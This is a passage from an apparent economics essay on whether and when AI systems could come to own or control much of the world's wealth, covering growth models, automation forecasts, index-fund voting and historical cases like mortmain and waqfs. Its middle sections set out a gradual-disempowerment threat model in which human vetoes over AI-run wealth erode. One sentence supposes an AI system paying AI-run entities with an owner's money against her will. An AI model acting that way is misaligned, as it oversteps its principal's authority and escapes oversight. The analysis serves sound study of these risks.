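### When machines can build more machines

Full automation removes the shortage of workers that normally makes extra capital less useful. Economists call the result an AK economy, after its equation:

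output = A × K

K is the capital stock and A is the output that each dollar of capital produces in a year. Suppose $100 of robots, chips and power stations each year produces $40 of goods and loses $10 of its value to wear and obsolescence. The return r is 30%, and it stays at 30% even after the capital stock has grown a thousandfold. If owners save two thirds of their income, the economy grows by 20% a year and doubles in under four years.

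In such an economy, r depends on how quickly the economy can copy itself. If automated mines, power stations and factories could together build a duplicate of themselves in a year, r would be 100%. Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of this kind and found that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth in nearly all of them, even if people still did all the research.

An economy could also behave like this for a limited time. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models firms that divide their capital between ordinary equipment and AI that does workers' tasks. As long as firms add the two in step, the amount of equipment per worker, human or AI, stays constant, and the return on capital doesn't fall. This phase ends when firms reach a limit on how much AI they can use, such as a shortage of power or data. Returns then decline again, as in an ordinary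 economy.

### When growth speeds itself up

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguished two kinds of growth explosion in 2019. In the first, machines do all the production and ideas improve at a steady rate. Productivity (A) then rises every year, and so do the return on capital (r) and the growth rate. The growth rate has no upper limit, but output is finite on every date. In the second, machines also do the research. More output funds more machines, which find more ideas, which raise output again. In the model, output can then become infinite by a particular date.

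Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth applied Jones's equation to AI software alone in 2025. In this version AI systems do all the research, and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so software takes the place of both researchers and ideas in the equation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) derives the result:

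growth rate of software = constant × software^(λ − β)

The ratio λ/β is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If it is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next one, and if it is below 1, progress slows down. At 1.5, one doubling of the AI workforce leads to one and a half doublings of efficiency, which enlarges the workforce by more than the original doubling did. At 0.5, it leads to only half a doubling, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

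Small changes in λ or β near the threshold greatly change the timetable. If λ exceeds β, the time until software becomes infinite is 1 ÷ ((λ − β) × starting growth rate). Recent estimates suggest that software efficiency roughly triples each year, a continuous growth rate of 110%. At that starting rate, with λ at 0.6, software becomes infinite after about nine years if β is 0.5, after three years if β is 0.3, and never if β is 0.7.

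No real quantity becomes infinite, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) reports that the researchers who proposed the software model treat infinite progress as a sign that the model has broken down. The paper also notes that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within a decade of the forecast, so that date passed with a little over eight billion people alive.

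### How uncertain the threshold is

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI estimated λ/β for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. When they measured research effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields, but the ranges were wide and included values below 1.

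Paper counts are a crude measure because they miss ideas borrowed from other fields. Language models, for example, rely on a technique that researchers first developed for computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also looked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing grew at a continuous rate of about 130% a year and its staff at about 85%. With two thirds of the weight on computing, research inputs grew by about 115% a year, while software efficiency grew by about 110%. These figures imply a λ/β of roughly 0.96, just below the threshold.

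Every estimate falls below 1 once Ho and Whitfill account for automation adding researchers but not chips. In their adjusted model, growth in the AI workforce alone contributes only a third as much as growth in both workforce and computing, which reduces 0.96 to about 0.32. If progress strictly required more computing for experiments, extra AI researchers could not cause an explosion at any value of λ/β. The correction would be too large if AI researchers learned to get the same answers from much smaller experiments, a possibility Ho and Whitfill recommend testing directly.

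The software equation also ignores how clever the researchers are. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, might achieve very little. So a model that only counts AI researchers could underestimate or overestimate progress.

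Feedback through the rest of the economy makes explosive growth easier to reach. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that help one another, with higher output funding more research in all of them. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years. The infinite output is a property of the model's equations, and the six-year timing assumes that software research is fully automated at the start.

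### Weak links

The main argument against very fast growth is that production needs many tasks, and the scarcest ones limit output. A hospital with unlimited computing still needs someone to move the patients. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links. In their model the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so even infinite output of most tasks leaves total output finite.

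Suppose 100 workers divide their time equally among 100 equally important tasks, and the elasticity is 0.5. If machines start doing half of the tasks in unlimited quantities and all the workers move to the other half, total output quadruples. If machines do 90 tasks, output rises 100-fold, and if they do 99, it rises 10,000-fold. Output remains limited until machines can do all 100 tasks.

A hundredfold gain is large, but machines don't take over 90% of tasks at once or do them in unlimited quantities. Jones and Tonetti therefore estimated how automation has worked in practice. Since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. Growth came mostly from moving tasks from people to machines. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of the productivity growth of the next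 73 years.

Jones and Tonetti then ran the model forward under two assumptions:

- If AI continues the pattern of past automation in American business, growth speeds up for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075.
- If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, after the last weak links disappear.

These results are preliminary, and they depend on estimates of which tasks firms automated in each year. Jones and Tonetti got these estimates by asking ChatGPT's research tool, and they call the measurement "heroic". A post on the Bayesian Investor blog, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), reports that growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to assume.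 According to the economist Wim Naudé, explosive growth is usually defined as growth of 30% a year or more.

Weak links may also be less restrictive than Jones and Tonetti suggest. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States. They calculate that it would have to be below about a third to prevent a massive rise in output when AI automates most tasks. But those estimates describe capital and labour in general, and people might be much harder to replace in the last few tasks that only they can do.

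People can save some of the wages they earn from the remaining human tasks, which also slows the growth of the AI share of wealth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects large gains only after firms have automated the vast majority of weak links. Until then, AI systems that own wealth would not earn the very high returns of an AK economy, and the humans they compete with would still earn wages.

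### Data and capital that reinforce each other

AI systems need examples of a task to learn it, and doing the task produces more examples. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models this loop. For instance, delivery robots record their mistakes and later robots make fewer, so firms use more robots and collect more data. Experience with one task can also help machines do similar tasks.

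If the amount of capital is fixed, automation in this model can begin quickly but always slows down. The share of tasks that people do follows a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before. In a simple case, a share that halved between the tenth and twentieth years would halve again by the fortieth and again by the eightieth. People keep doing the last tasks because machines that could do them are more useful elsewhere.

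But if owners can invest in more capital, growth becomes explosive in finite time, even if tasks are strong complements, extra data helps less and less, and machines wear out quickly. Wages stagnate meanwhile. In the model, data does not wear out as machines do, so every investment adds to a permanent stock of experience. Real data can go out of date, for example when customers' tastes or building methods change, which would weaken the loop. Farboodi and colleagues give a reason to expect the last weak links to disappear, but they do not say when.

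### When full automation might begin

Full automation means machines can do all economically valuable work, including physical work. Most forecasts are about an earlier point, when AI can do the work of researchers or office workers.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the best-known recent example, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November 2026. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. An AI company would then rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

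Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR thought that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. That is a good reason to shorten the forecast, but also to be wary of the revised model. They also tried several simpler methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

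In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then grew less comfortable doing so. He objects that faster AI research is evidence only about AI research. Reaching expert performance in every field may require data that research inside an AI company cannot provide, such as records of how lawyers or managers handle unusual cases. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration.

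Other views vary widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon. He also discusses the many sceptics. Faster forecasts have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster.

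That record is weaker evidence about physical work, because robots have to be manufactured. About 4.7 million industrial robots were in use in 2024, most of them arms that do one job in a factory. If replacing human physical labour took a billion robots, the stock would have to double almost eight times. That would take about eight years if it doubled every year and 15 if it doubled every two years. The stock grew by 9% in 2024, and at that rate it would take about 62 years. Even if AI could do all office work by 2028, full automation before the mid-2030s would therefore require robot production to grow far faster than it has.

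### What savers and interest rates imply

People who expected full automation soon would have reasons to change their behaviour now. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models one of them, which is that households would receive AI labour in proportion to their wealth when transformative AI arrives. In the model, AI then takes over all human jobs, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. The total amount of labour stays the same, but the wages go to whoever controls the AI systems.

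Each household therefore saves more to claim a larger share. But when every household does this, none gets ahead, and all have consumed less. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

The race pushes up interest rates years before the technology arrives. People want capital as a claim on future AI labour as well as for the goods it produces, so bonds have to pay more to compete. With arrival dates based on published AI forecasts, the one-year interest rate rises to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the race. Meanwhile, the extra saving lowers the rent that machines earn.

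The model has no AI owners, but it allocates control of AI labour in proportion to wealth. Under that rule, an AI system that owns nothing on the day of full automation would receive no labour, and one with 0.01% of all wealth would receive 0.01% of the labour. The switch to AI labour would then leave s unchanged. People who had saved more beforehand would also have reduced the spending difference that favours AI owners. The result would be different if AI labour went disproportionately to the richest owners, which Maresca considers likely. In one of his variants, an owner with twice as much wealth gets four times as much labour. A single large AI-run fund would gain from that at the expense of ordinary households.

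Actual interest rates have been far below 10%. In 2025, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 2% a year above inflation. Taken at face value, this suggests that most investors did not expect explosive growth soon. If everyone were certain that the economy and their own spending were about to grow by 30% a year, few would lend at 2%, because they would rather spend some of their future wealth now.

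Uncertainty makes this evidence much less conclusive. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) start from company spending. Five technology firms invested $381 billion in 2025 and were forecast to invest $755 billion in 2026. To justify the investment expected by 2027, productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7-fold. AI would add between 5 and 58 percentage points to total American growth by 2030, depending on whether further jumps follow. Over the long run, the economy would grow by about 7% a year on average.

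Yet the safe interest rate in their model rises by only about half a percentage point. Because the boom might not come, cautious investors still want safe bonds, and the extra return they demand for holding shares rises by about three percentage points. A real interest rate of 2% or 3% is therefore compatible with a substantial chance of very fast growth, but harder to reconcile with near certainty of it.

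In Caballero's model, investment raises the interest rate while firms are installing AI capital, but the rate later falls below its old level because more income goes to wealthy owners who save most of it. A high interest rate would therefore be a sign of the transition, but a low one could come before or after it.

### From growth rates to dates

The table shows the times for the example from the start of this section. People spend four percentage points more of their wealth each year than AI owners do, and AI owners earn a return a fifth higher than r. The times come from the odds formula, with transfers set to zero.

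| Economy | r | Gap from spending | Gap from returns | Total gap | From 1% to half | From $100 million to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-endogenous growth, similar to today | 5% | 4 points | 1 point | 5 points | 92 years | 311 years |
| AK economy | 30% | 4 points | 6 points | 10 points | 46 years | 156 years |
| Very fast AK economy | 100% | 4 points | 20 points | 24 points | 19 years | 65 years |

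In a growth explosion, r would keep rising. If it started at 5% and doubled every five years, AI owners' share of wealth would rise from 1% to half in about 28 years, by which time r would be nearly 250%.

Almost all of the difference between these economies comes from assuming that the AI advantage in returns grows with r. If AI owners earned exactly r, they would differ from people only in spending, and every row would show 115 years, as before. In the growth explosion, they would then hold only about 3% of wealth after 28 years. If they always earned one percentage point more than people, every row would show 92 years.

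The advantage would grow with r only if AI owners kept finding better investments than people with AI advisers could. Even at an r of 5%, a fifth may overstate the advantage.

Fast growth might also end before it changes the shares much. At an r of 30%, AI owners who spent nothing would need 46 years to reach half, and people's wealth would grow about 150,000-fold in that time. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries only about 9,000 times as much energy as people use today. Output could grow faster than energy use, but probably not by that much, so shortages of energy and land would likely lower returns before the 46 years were over.

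Suppose growth stopped once people's wealth had risen a thousandfold. AI owners who began with 1% of all wealth would end with about 13% if r had been 30%, but only about 5% if r had been 100%. A faster economy reaches its limits sooner, so a difference in spending has less time to change each group's share.

A delay in full automation would delay an AI majority by a shorter time. Suppose AI systems owned 1% of all wealth in 2035. If full automation then raised r to 30%, they would own half in about 2081. If r stayed at 5% until 2045 and then rose to 30%, they would own half in about 2086, because their share would have kept growing slowly in the meantime.

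Even at an r of 100%, AI owners starting from $100 million would take 46 of the 65 years to reach 1% of wealth. With a transfer rate of 0.1%, they would pass 1% in about ten years, even without a growth gap.

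## Can control pass to AI while people keep ownership?

Control can pass to AI systems without any change in ownership or the law. Shareholders of large companies lost day-to-day control to managers about a century ago, and savers have since handed much of their voting power to a few fund managers. Both groups kept their claim to the profits. AI systems probably control less than 0.01% of the world's wealth today, because people can still overrule almost all the software that handles their money. That share could grow much faster than the share AI systems own, since owners often earn more by delegating.

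### Owners who don't decide

Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described the separation of ownership and control in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). Large American companies had so many small shareholders that none of them could hold the managers to account. Suppose 100,000 people each own $1,000 of a railway, and its president wastes $1 million a year on a grand headquarters. Each shareholder loses $10 a year, far less than it would cost to organise the others to remove him. The president therefore stays in his job, and the shareholders never use their right to dismiss him, though they still own their shares and receive dividends.

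An AI system could one day be in the president's position. Whether it is depends on how much the owner has delegated.

| Level of delegation | Example | AI-controlled wealth? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A program suggests selling a share, and the investor decides | No |
| Execution within limits | The investor orders the sale of 10,000 shares by Friday, and a program chooses the moments to sell | No |
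| Discretion with a veto | A program runs the portfolio, and the investor can reverse its trades or close the account | No |
| Discretion without an effective veto | A program runs a company's purchasing, and the company would fail if anyone switched it off | Yes |

An owner can move down this table, giving the AI more control, without signing anything. A manager who studies every recommendation at first but approves them all unread within a year has given the program discretion, though its official job is still to advise.

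### When a veto stops working

An effective veto, as defined earlier, requires owners to know about a decision in time, understand it, and be able to refuse it without unacceptable losses. Owners can meet any two of these conditions without meeting the third.

A program's speed matters only relative to how long its decisions can be reversed. Nobody can stop a program that buys shares in a thousandth of a second, but the owner can sell them the next morning, usually at a small loss. A program that takes an hour to sign a 20-year electricity contract may leave its owner with less control, even though it is much slower.

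People can lose track of what a system is doing because it does too much for them to check. If a system makes 10,000 purchases a day and a person needs five minutes to check each one, reviewing a day's purchases would take 104 working days. Checking a random 100 of them would almost certainly reveal a fault that affected 5% of purchases, but would have a 99% chance of missing a single disastrous one.

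Refusing AI management can also become too expensive. If a saver could earn 7% a year with an AI manager and 5% without one, taking her money back would leave her with 43% less after 30 years. She might accept that, but a pension fund that had promised its members 7% could not accept the lower return.

An owner could test her veto by occasionally overruling the AI system and recording how long that takes and what it costs. She would not need to follow every decision the system makes. Her veto still works if she can judge the results, dismiss the system and replace it with something she can control.

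### Index funds and shareholder votes

Index funds are the best-measured large-scale case of savers giving up control of wealth they still own. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the 500 large American companies in the S&P 500. Savers receive the gains, but the fund's manager usually casts the shareholder votes. BlackRock, the largest manager, looked after $15.3 trillion in June 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *BlackRock rides to record $15.3 trillion in assets* (2026). These assets equal 2.7% of the world's household wealth, and nearly all of them belong to clients.

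*Big Three Power, and Why It Matters* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2022) found that the combined stake of the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in a typical S&P 500 company rose from 7.1% in 2000 to 21.9% in 2021. Their share of the votes cast was higher, at 27.5%, because they vote consistently and many other shareholders don't vote. Bebchuk and Hirst had earlier extended the trend of 2008 to 2017 to project that the three managers would cast 34.3% of votes in 2028 and 40.8% in 2038. However, the share was slightly lower in 2021 than in 2019, which is a reason for caution about the projection.

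Coates (2024), a law professor at Harvard, calls this the "Problem of Twelve" because he expects a dozen people or fewer to soon control most public companies. Hu, Bishop and Partnoy (2026) write in *Mirror Voting* that about a dozen professionals at the three managers already vote for millions of savers who never see a ballot. The paper describes this as the reverse of the situation that worried Berle and Means, in which scattered shareholders faced powerful managers.

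The fund managers reply that they compete for clients and have much less power than these figures suggest. Barbara Novick, then BlackRock's vice chairman, pointed out that many of the largest managers of 1990 no longer exist. She and a colleague also argued that the three managers do not coordinate their votes, that outside advisers sway many other investors, and that few votes are close. Bebchuk and Hirst answer that large funds are cheaper to run, which protects the three from new competitors, and that their votes are correlated. Directors also change course to avoid a visible protest, even in a vote they would win.

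Competition pushes fund managers to lower fees but puts very little pressure on how they vote. Suppose a manager charges 0.05% a year and spends $1 million supervising a company, which raises the value of the fund's holding by $100 million. The savers get that gain, while the manager's fees rise by $50,000 a year. Bebchuk and Hirst conclude that managers supervise too little and defer too much to company executives. Semafor's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* reports figures that fit this conclusion. Vanguard supported only 8.6% of the candidates who challenged sitting directors, State Street 11% and BlackRock 14%.

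Votes are also a poor measure of influence. *All Shareholder Votes Are Not Created Equal* (Heath, Huang and Shu, 2026) finds that a director's chance of staying on a board is more than twice as sensitive to opposition from active funds, which pick their shares, as to opposition from passive ones. The evidence suggests that this is because active funds can sell their shares. An AI system that ran a portfolio could both vote and sell, so it might have more influence than an index fund with the same stake.

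Hu and his co-authors calculated that only 12 of 644,954 shareholder vote results from 2005 to 2025 would have changed if index funds had voted in the same proportions as other shareholders. Most of these votes were presumably routine, and the count misses anything directors did to avoid a fight. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a dozen people run corporate America.

Fund managers have begun to offer savers a say in shareholder votes, but many savers don't want to make the decisions themselves. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* that more than 900 funds now let savers state how they want their shares voted, up from about 400 a year earlier. At Vanguard, 507,000 savers with $151.3 billion had joined by July 2026, up from 82,000 savers with $9 billion the year before. Weighted by assets, 38% of the choices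 went to a policy of siding with the company's board, and another 28% to the funds' own policy. BlackRock's *2025 Global Voting Spotlight* (2025) reports that clients use its scheme for $784 billion of its $6.9 trillion in index shares. That is about 11%, the same proportion as in 2022.

Regulators can also change who votes shares without changing who owns them. In December 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission said that investment managers and their clients may agree that the manager will not vote at all. Its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* applies this to index funds and to funds that choose shares by formula. If the three largest managers stopped voting, about a quarter of the votes at large American companies would not be cast.

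### Trading programs, robo-advisers and Aladdin

Headlines about automated finance usually give trading volumes or the value of assets on a platform. Neither measures AI-controlled wealth.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, account for just over half of American share trading, according to WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results*. The article's range for Europe, 24% to 43%, dates from May 2013 and is based on a sample of 100 stocks, according to CMS's *ESMA* (2014). In India, algorithms generate more than half of share trading on the National Stock Exchange, according to Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump*. Crisil Coalition Greenwich reports that traders at investment firms use algorithms for about 35% of their volume.

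The investment firms mostly use algorithms to execute trades within limits. For example, a person decides to sell $50 million of shares, and the algorithm divides the order into small pieces. High-frequency firms give their programs discretion, but they cap losses and can halt trading. They also own little compared with what they trade. A firm that bought and sold $100 million of shares 20 times in a day would trade $4 billion of shares and might own none overnight.

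Robo-advisers have discretion over clients' money, subject to a human veto. They choose a mix of funds based on a client's answers to a questionnaire, then buy and sell without asking again. Betterment, a large American robo-adviser, reported managing about $70 billion in 1.3 million accounts. Its clients can withdraw their money, and its staff can change the program, much of which follows simple rules. Ten companies of this size would manage 0.12% of the world's household wealth.

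Aladdin, BlackRock's software for managing investments and measuring their risks, mainly gives advice. BlackRock says it helps investment managers make "more informed investment decisions". Press reports from about 2020 put the assets on the platform at more than $20 trillion, and there seems to be no recent official total. BlackRock is now building AI into all of Aladdin, according to Funds Society's *BlackRock’s Aladdin revenues increase by 13%*, so the software may carry out more decisions as well as inform them.

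Shareholder voting shows how advice could turn into control. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management business, which manages more than $7 trillion, stopped using outside firms that recommend how to vote and replaced them with its own AI platform, Proxy IQ. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, warns that JPMorgan may have made itself the new gatekeeper. That would give power to JPMorgan rather than to its software. According to Private Banker International's *JPMorgan ends proxy advisers*, the platform makes recommendations to portfolio managers, so its role is advisory.

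But the platform covers more than 3,000 annual meetings. If each meeting had ten votes and ten people spent 60 working days reviewing them, they would have less than ten minutes per vote. They could catch a strange recommendation but could rarely redo the analysis. The law still holds the manager responsible. Dechert's *SEC IM Director Shares Views on Proxy Voting* reports that the SEC official Brian Daly sees opportunities in AI-assisted voting analysis, as long as managers meet their duties to clients.

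### How competition could remove the veto

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how people could lose control of the economy without any AI system seizing it:

1. AI systems become better and faster than people at choosing investments, suppliers and staff.
2. Companies that insist on close human oversight fall behind, and investors move their money to companies that delegate.
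3. People stop training for work that they expect machines to do, so fewer of them could take the decisions back.
4. AI systems do so much work, so quickly, that people can no longer oversee it.

People might stay rich even as control passes to AI. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live well on dividends or state payments but no longer decide what the economy produces. In their more extreme scenario, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people struggle to afford necessities.

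Competition would shift control to AI systems slowly if it worked only through successful companies growing faster. If wealth that AI systems run without a human veto grew three percentage points a year faster than wealth that people supervise, it would take 153 years to go from 1% of the total to half. But owners can also copy their rivals. If they also gave up their veto over 5% of the wealth they still supervised each year, AI systems would control half in about 12 years, even starting from nothing. The argument therefore depends mostly on how readily owners give up their veto.

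*Gradual Disempowerment* also assumes that nothing interrupts the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they combine gradual human disempowerment with uninterrupted technological progress. A crash that people blamed on unsupervised systems could lead owners to take back control or governments to require human approval.

### Whether owners could dismiss the system

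A more basic objection is that an owner who delegates to an obedient system keeps control. She could instruct it to report any decision she would probably dislike, to avoid contracts she could not cancel, and to hand over the accounts whenever she asked. She could also use a second system to check the first, and stop using both if the results disappointed her.

This objection is persuasive for savings in shares and bonds, which an owner can move within days. It is weaker for a company whose factories, orders and staff schedules all depend on one system, because replacing that system might stop production for months. And switching restores control only if people can overrule the new system. If every competitive system works too fast for people to follow, an owner who switches still has no veto.

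Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system follow its designer's intentions would not be enough to keep people in control. An owner who asks for the highest possible return may get it partly because the system no longer waits for her approval. She chooses this freely, but owners who still require approval earn less, so they face growing pressure to give it up too.

Index funds offer some support for this view. Savers could leave at any time, but low cost was a main attraction of these funds, and investing in them gave the managers control of the votes. Index funds also suggest that losing control may do owners little harm for a long time, since the managers hardly ever used their votes to defeat what other shareholders wanted. An obedient AI system might serve an owner well for decades. Her wealth would still be AI-controlled if she could no longer stop the system, because she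 would then depend entirely on its goals continuing to match hers.

### How much wealth AI systems control now

There seems to be no published estimate of AI-controlled wealth, so any range depends on assumptions. The low end is the earlier working figure of $100 million, which applies if people have an effective veto over almost everything except a few cryptocurrency wallets.

For a high-end estimate, suppose that programs with discretion manage $3 trillion worldwide, including robo-advisers' accounts, computer-run funds and trading firms' own capital, and that nobody could effectively overrule them on 1% of it. AI systems would then control $30 billion, or 0.005% of the world's household wealth. The 1% is probably too high, because the firms running these programs employ people to stop any that misbehave.

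A single best guess for AI-controlled wealth is one or two billion dollars, or about 0.0003%, though this could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Counting the wrong assets would cause a much larger error. If all the assets on Aladdin counted as AI-controlled, the share would be about 3.5%, more than 600 times the high end.

### Why control could come decades before title

People have much better reasons to give AI control of their wealth than to give up ownership. An owner who delegates control keeps the income and may earn more, but she would lose her wealth by giving it to an AI-run entity, and courts might not even recognise the gift.

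Each year between 2000 and 2021, the three largest index fund managers gained about 0.83% of the shares they did not already manage in a typical S&P 500 company. The table shows how long AI systems would take to gain control of the world's wealth at that pace and at two faster ones, assuming they start with none and the wealth they control grows at the same rate as the rest.

| Share of remaining human-controlled wealth passing to AI control each year | Time to 10% of all wealth | Time to half |
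|---|---|---|
| 0.83% (pace of the index funds) | 13 years | 84 years |
| 2% | 5 years | 35 years |
| 5% | 2 years | 14 years |

Ownership would probably pass to AI more slowly than control. Suppose courts accepted AI-run entities as owners today, people gave them 0.01% of human wealth each year, and their wealth grew ten percentage points a year faster than people's. AI systems would own 10% of all wealth after 47 years and half after 69. Even if control passed only at the pace of the index funds, AI systems would control 10% of wealth 34 years before they owned that much. If control passed at 5% a year, they would control half of all wealth 55 years before they owned half. If courts and legislatures never accepted such owners, AI-owned wealth would stay near zero however much AI systems controlled.

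AI control could also speed up the transfer of ownership, because an AI system that runs a fortune decides whom to pay. If AI-run entities could own property, the system could buy services from them with the owner's money, and the owner could not stop it. Payments of 2% of the remaining fortune each year would use up a third of it in 20 years, before counting any returns.

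## What stopped past concentrations of wealth?

Governments stopped the largest past concentrations of wealth. Henry VIII seized the land of England's monasteries, and Ottoman and Turkish governments took over the religious endowments called waqfs. The banker Peter Thellusson and Benjamin Franklin each left money to grow for generations, but both funds grew less than planned because of costs, poor management and spending. Between 1914 and 1980 the richest Europeans lost about two thirds of their share of national wealth, and historians still argue over how much of this was due to wars. An AI that owned wealth would escape several of these limits, and the strongest of the remaining limits work only while the state is more powerful than the owner.

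### Monasteries and the dead hand

A medieval English lord made money when a tenant died. The heir paid him a fee to take over the land. If the heir was a child, the lord kept most of the land's income until the child grew up, and if there was no heir, he got the land back. A monastery never died, so if a tenant gave it a farm, the lord lost these benefits for good. Lawyers said such land was in mortmain, or "dead hand".

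The encyclopedia entry *Mortmain* traces the first restriction on mortmain to a revision of Magna Carta in 1217. Edward I issued a stricter statute in 1279. Fordham University's *Statute of Mortmain, 1279* describes the statute's target as "immortal institutions" that would put land beyond the state's control and taxes. In 1290 Edward gave free tenants the right to sell their land, but not into mortmain.

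Edward gave everyone in a position to notice an unauthorized gift of land a reason to stop it. If a tenant gave land to a monastery without permission, his lord could seize it. If the lord did nothing, the next lord up could take it, and after him the king.

People evaded the rules. The Encyclopaedia Britannica of 1860 describes tenants who put up the crosses of the Templars and Hospitallers, two privileged religious orders, to escape what they owed their lords. Thorney Abbey, in the Fens, broke the mortmain law by making scores of small purchases. Other religious houses had a friend hold the title to land and pass them the income, until Parliament extended the ban to this arrangement in 1391. Kings also sold licences to ignore the ban, so it came to work partly as a tax.

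Estimates of how much of England's land the monasteries owned by the 1530s vary widely. *Recycling the Monastic building* (Hare, 2003) gives about a fifth, and *Dissolving the Dissolute?* (2008) gives 5 to 15%. Godalming College's *The Dissolution of the Monasteries, 1536-1538* gives about a third, but that may include land belonging to the rest of the Church.

Even the highest figure implies that the Church's share of land grew very slowly. In 1086, when William the Conqueror surveyed his kingdom, bishops and monasteries together held about a quarter of its land by value. To reach a third in 450 years, their holdings had to grow only slightly faster than everyone else's, by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Some historians doubt that the Church was gaining land at a threatening rate even before 1279, so the statutes can't fully explain the slow growth.

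Henry VIII ended monastic ownership altogether. Early in his reign, England had 825 religious houses, housing about 7,500 men and 1,800 women. He began closing them in 1536, survived a large rebellion in the north that winter, and had taken all their property within four years. According to Hare, the Crown had sold most of it within another ten years.

Those sales made the seizure hard to reverse. When Henry's daughter Mary restored Catholicism in the 1550s, she left the land with its buyers, who were by then too powerful to dispossess. The sales also did not spread the wealth very far. Peyton traced the buyers' surnames through three centuries of tax records and found that families with those names were still richer than others well into the nineteenth century.

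### Waqfs

A waqf is property that its owner permanently sets aside, under Islamic law, to pay for a service such as a school, a fountain or a soup kitchen. Kuran (2001), in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law*, describes a bargain in which owners provided these services and gained security for their property, because a sultan would hesitate to confiscate something dedicated to God. A founder could also name himself and his descendants as paid managers, which kept some of the income in the family.

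Waqfs grew far larger than European charities. *Keeping while Giving* (Adıgüzel and Kuran, 2024) puts private philanthropy in preindustrial Western Europe at no more than 1% of private wealth. The magazine *The Fountain* reports that waqf kitchens in Istanbul fed up to 30,000 people a day at the end of the eighteenth century, about 4% of the population, and that waqfs owned three quarters of Turkey's arable land in 1923. The land figure is best treated as an upper limit, because it may include land whose taxes went to a waqf while the state kept the title. Nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of how fast waqfs grew.

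A waqf's manager was supposed to follow the founder's instructions exactly, even when they no longer made sense. Managers often got around them, and Kuran argues that this gradually eroded the system's legitimacy. Managers needed a judge's permission to change the rules, which encouraged bribery.

Waqfs also gained little political power from their property. Kuran (2013) concludes that they left the state largely unrestrained. Each was a separate fund tied to its own purpose, and they could not easily pool their money to oppose a sultan. In the 1470s Mehmed II took over a large number of them. His son gave many back, but in 1826 Mahmud II created a ministry that collected waqf income, and the Turkish Republic later put waqfs under a state directorate.

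*Economic Harbingers of Political Modernization* (Cansunar and Kuran, 2019) finds that wealth had been moving away from Muslim clerics and other conservative groups throughout the 1700s. In 1839, Ottoman leaders began to dismantle the traditional institutions those groups supported. On this account, the state acted only after the groups had already been weakened by their loss of wealth.

### Peter Thellusson's will

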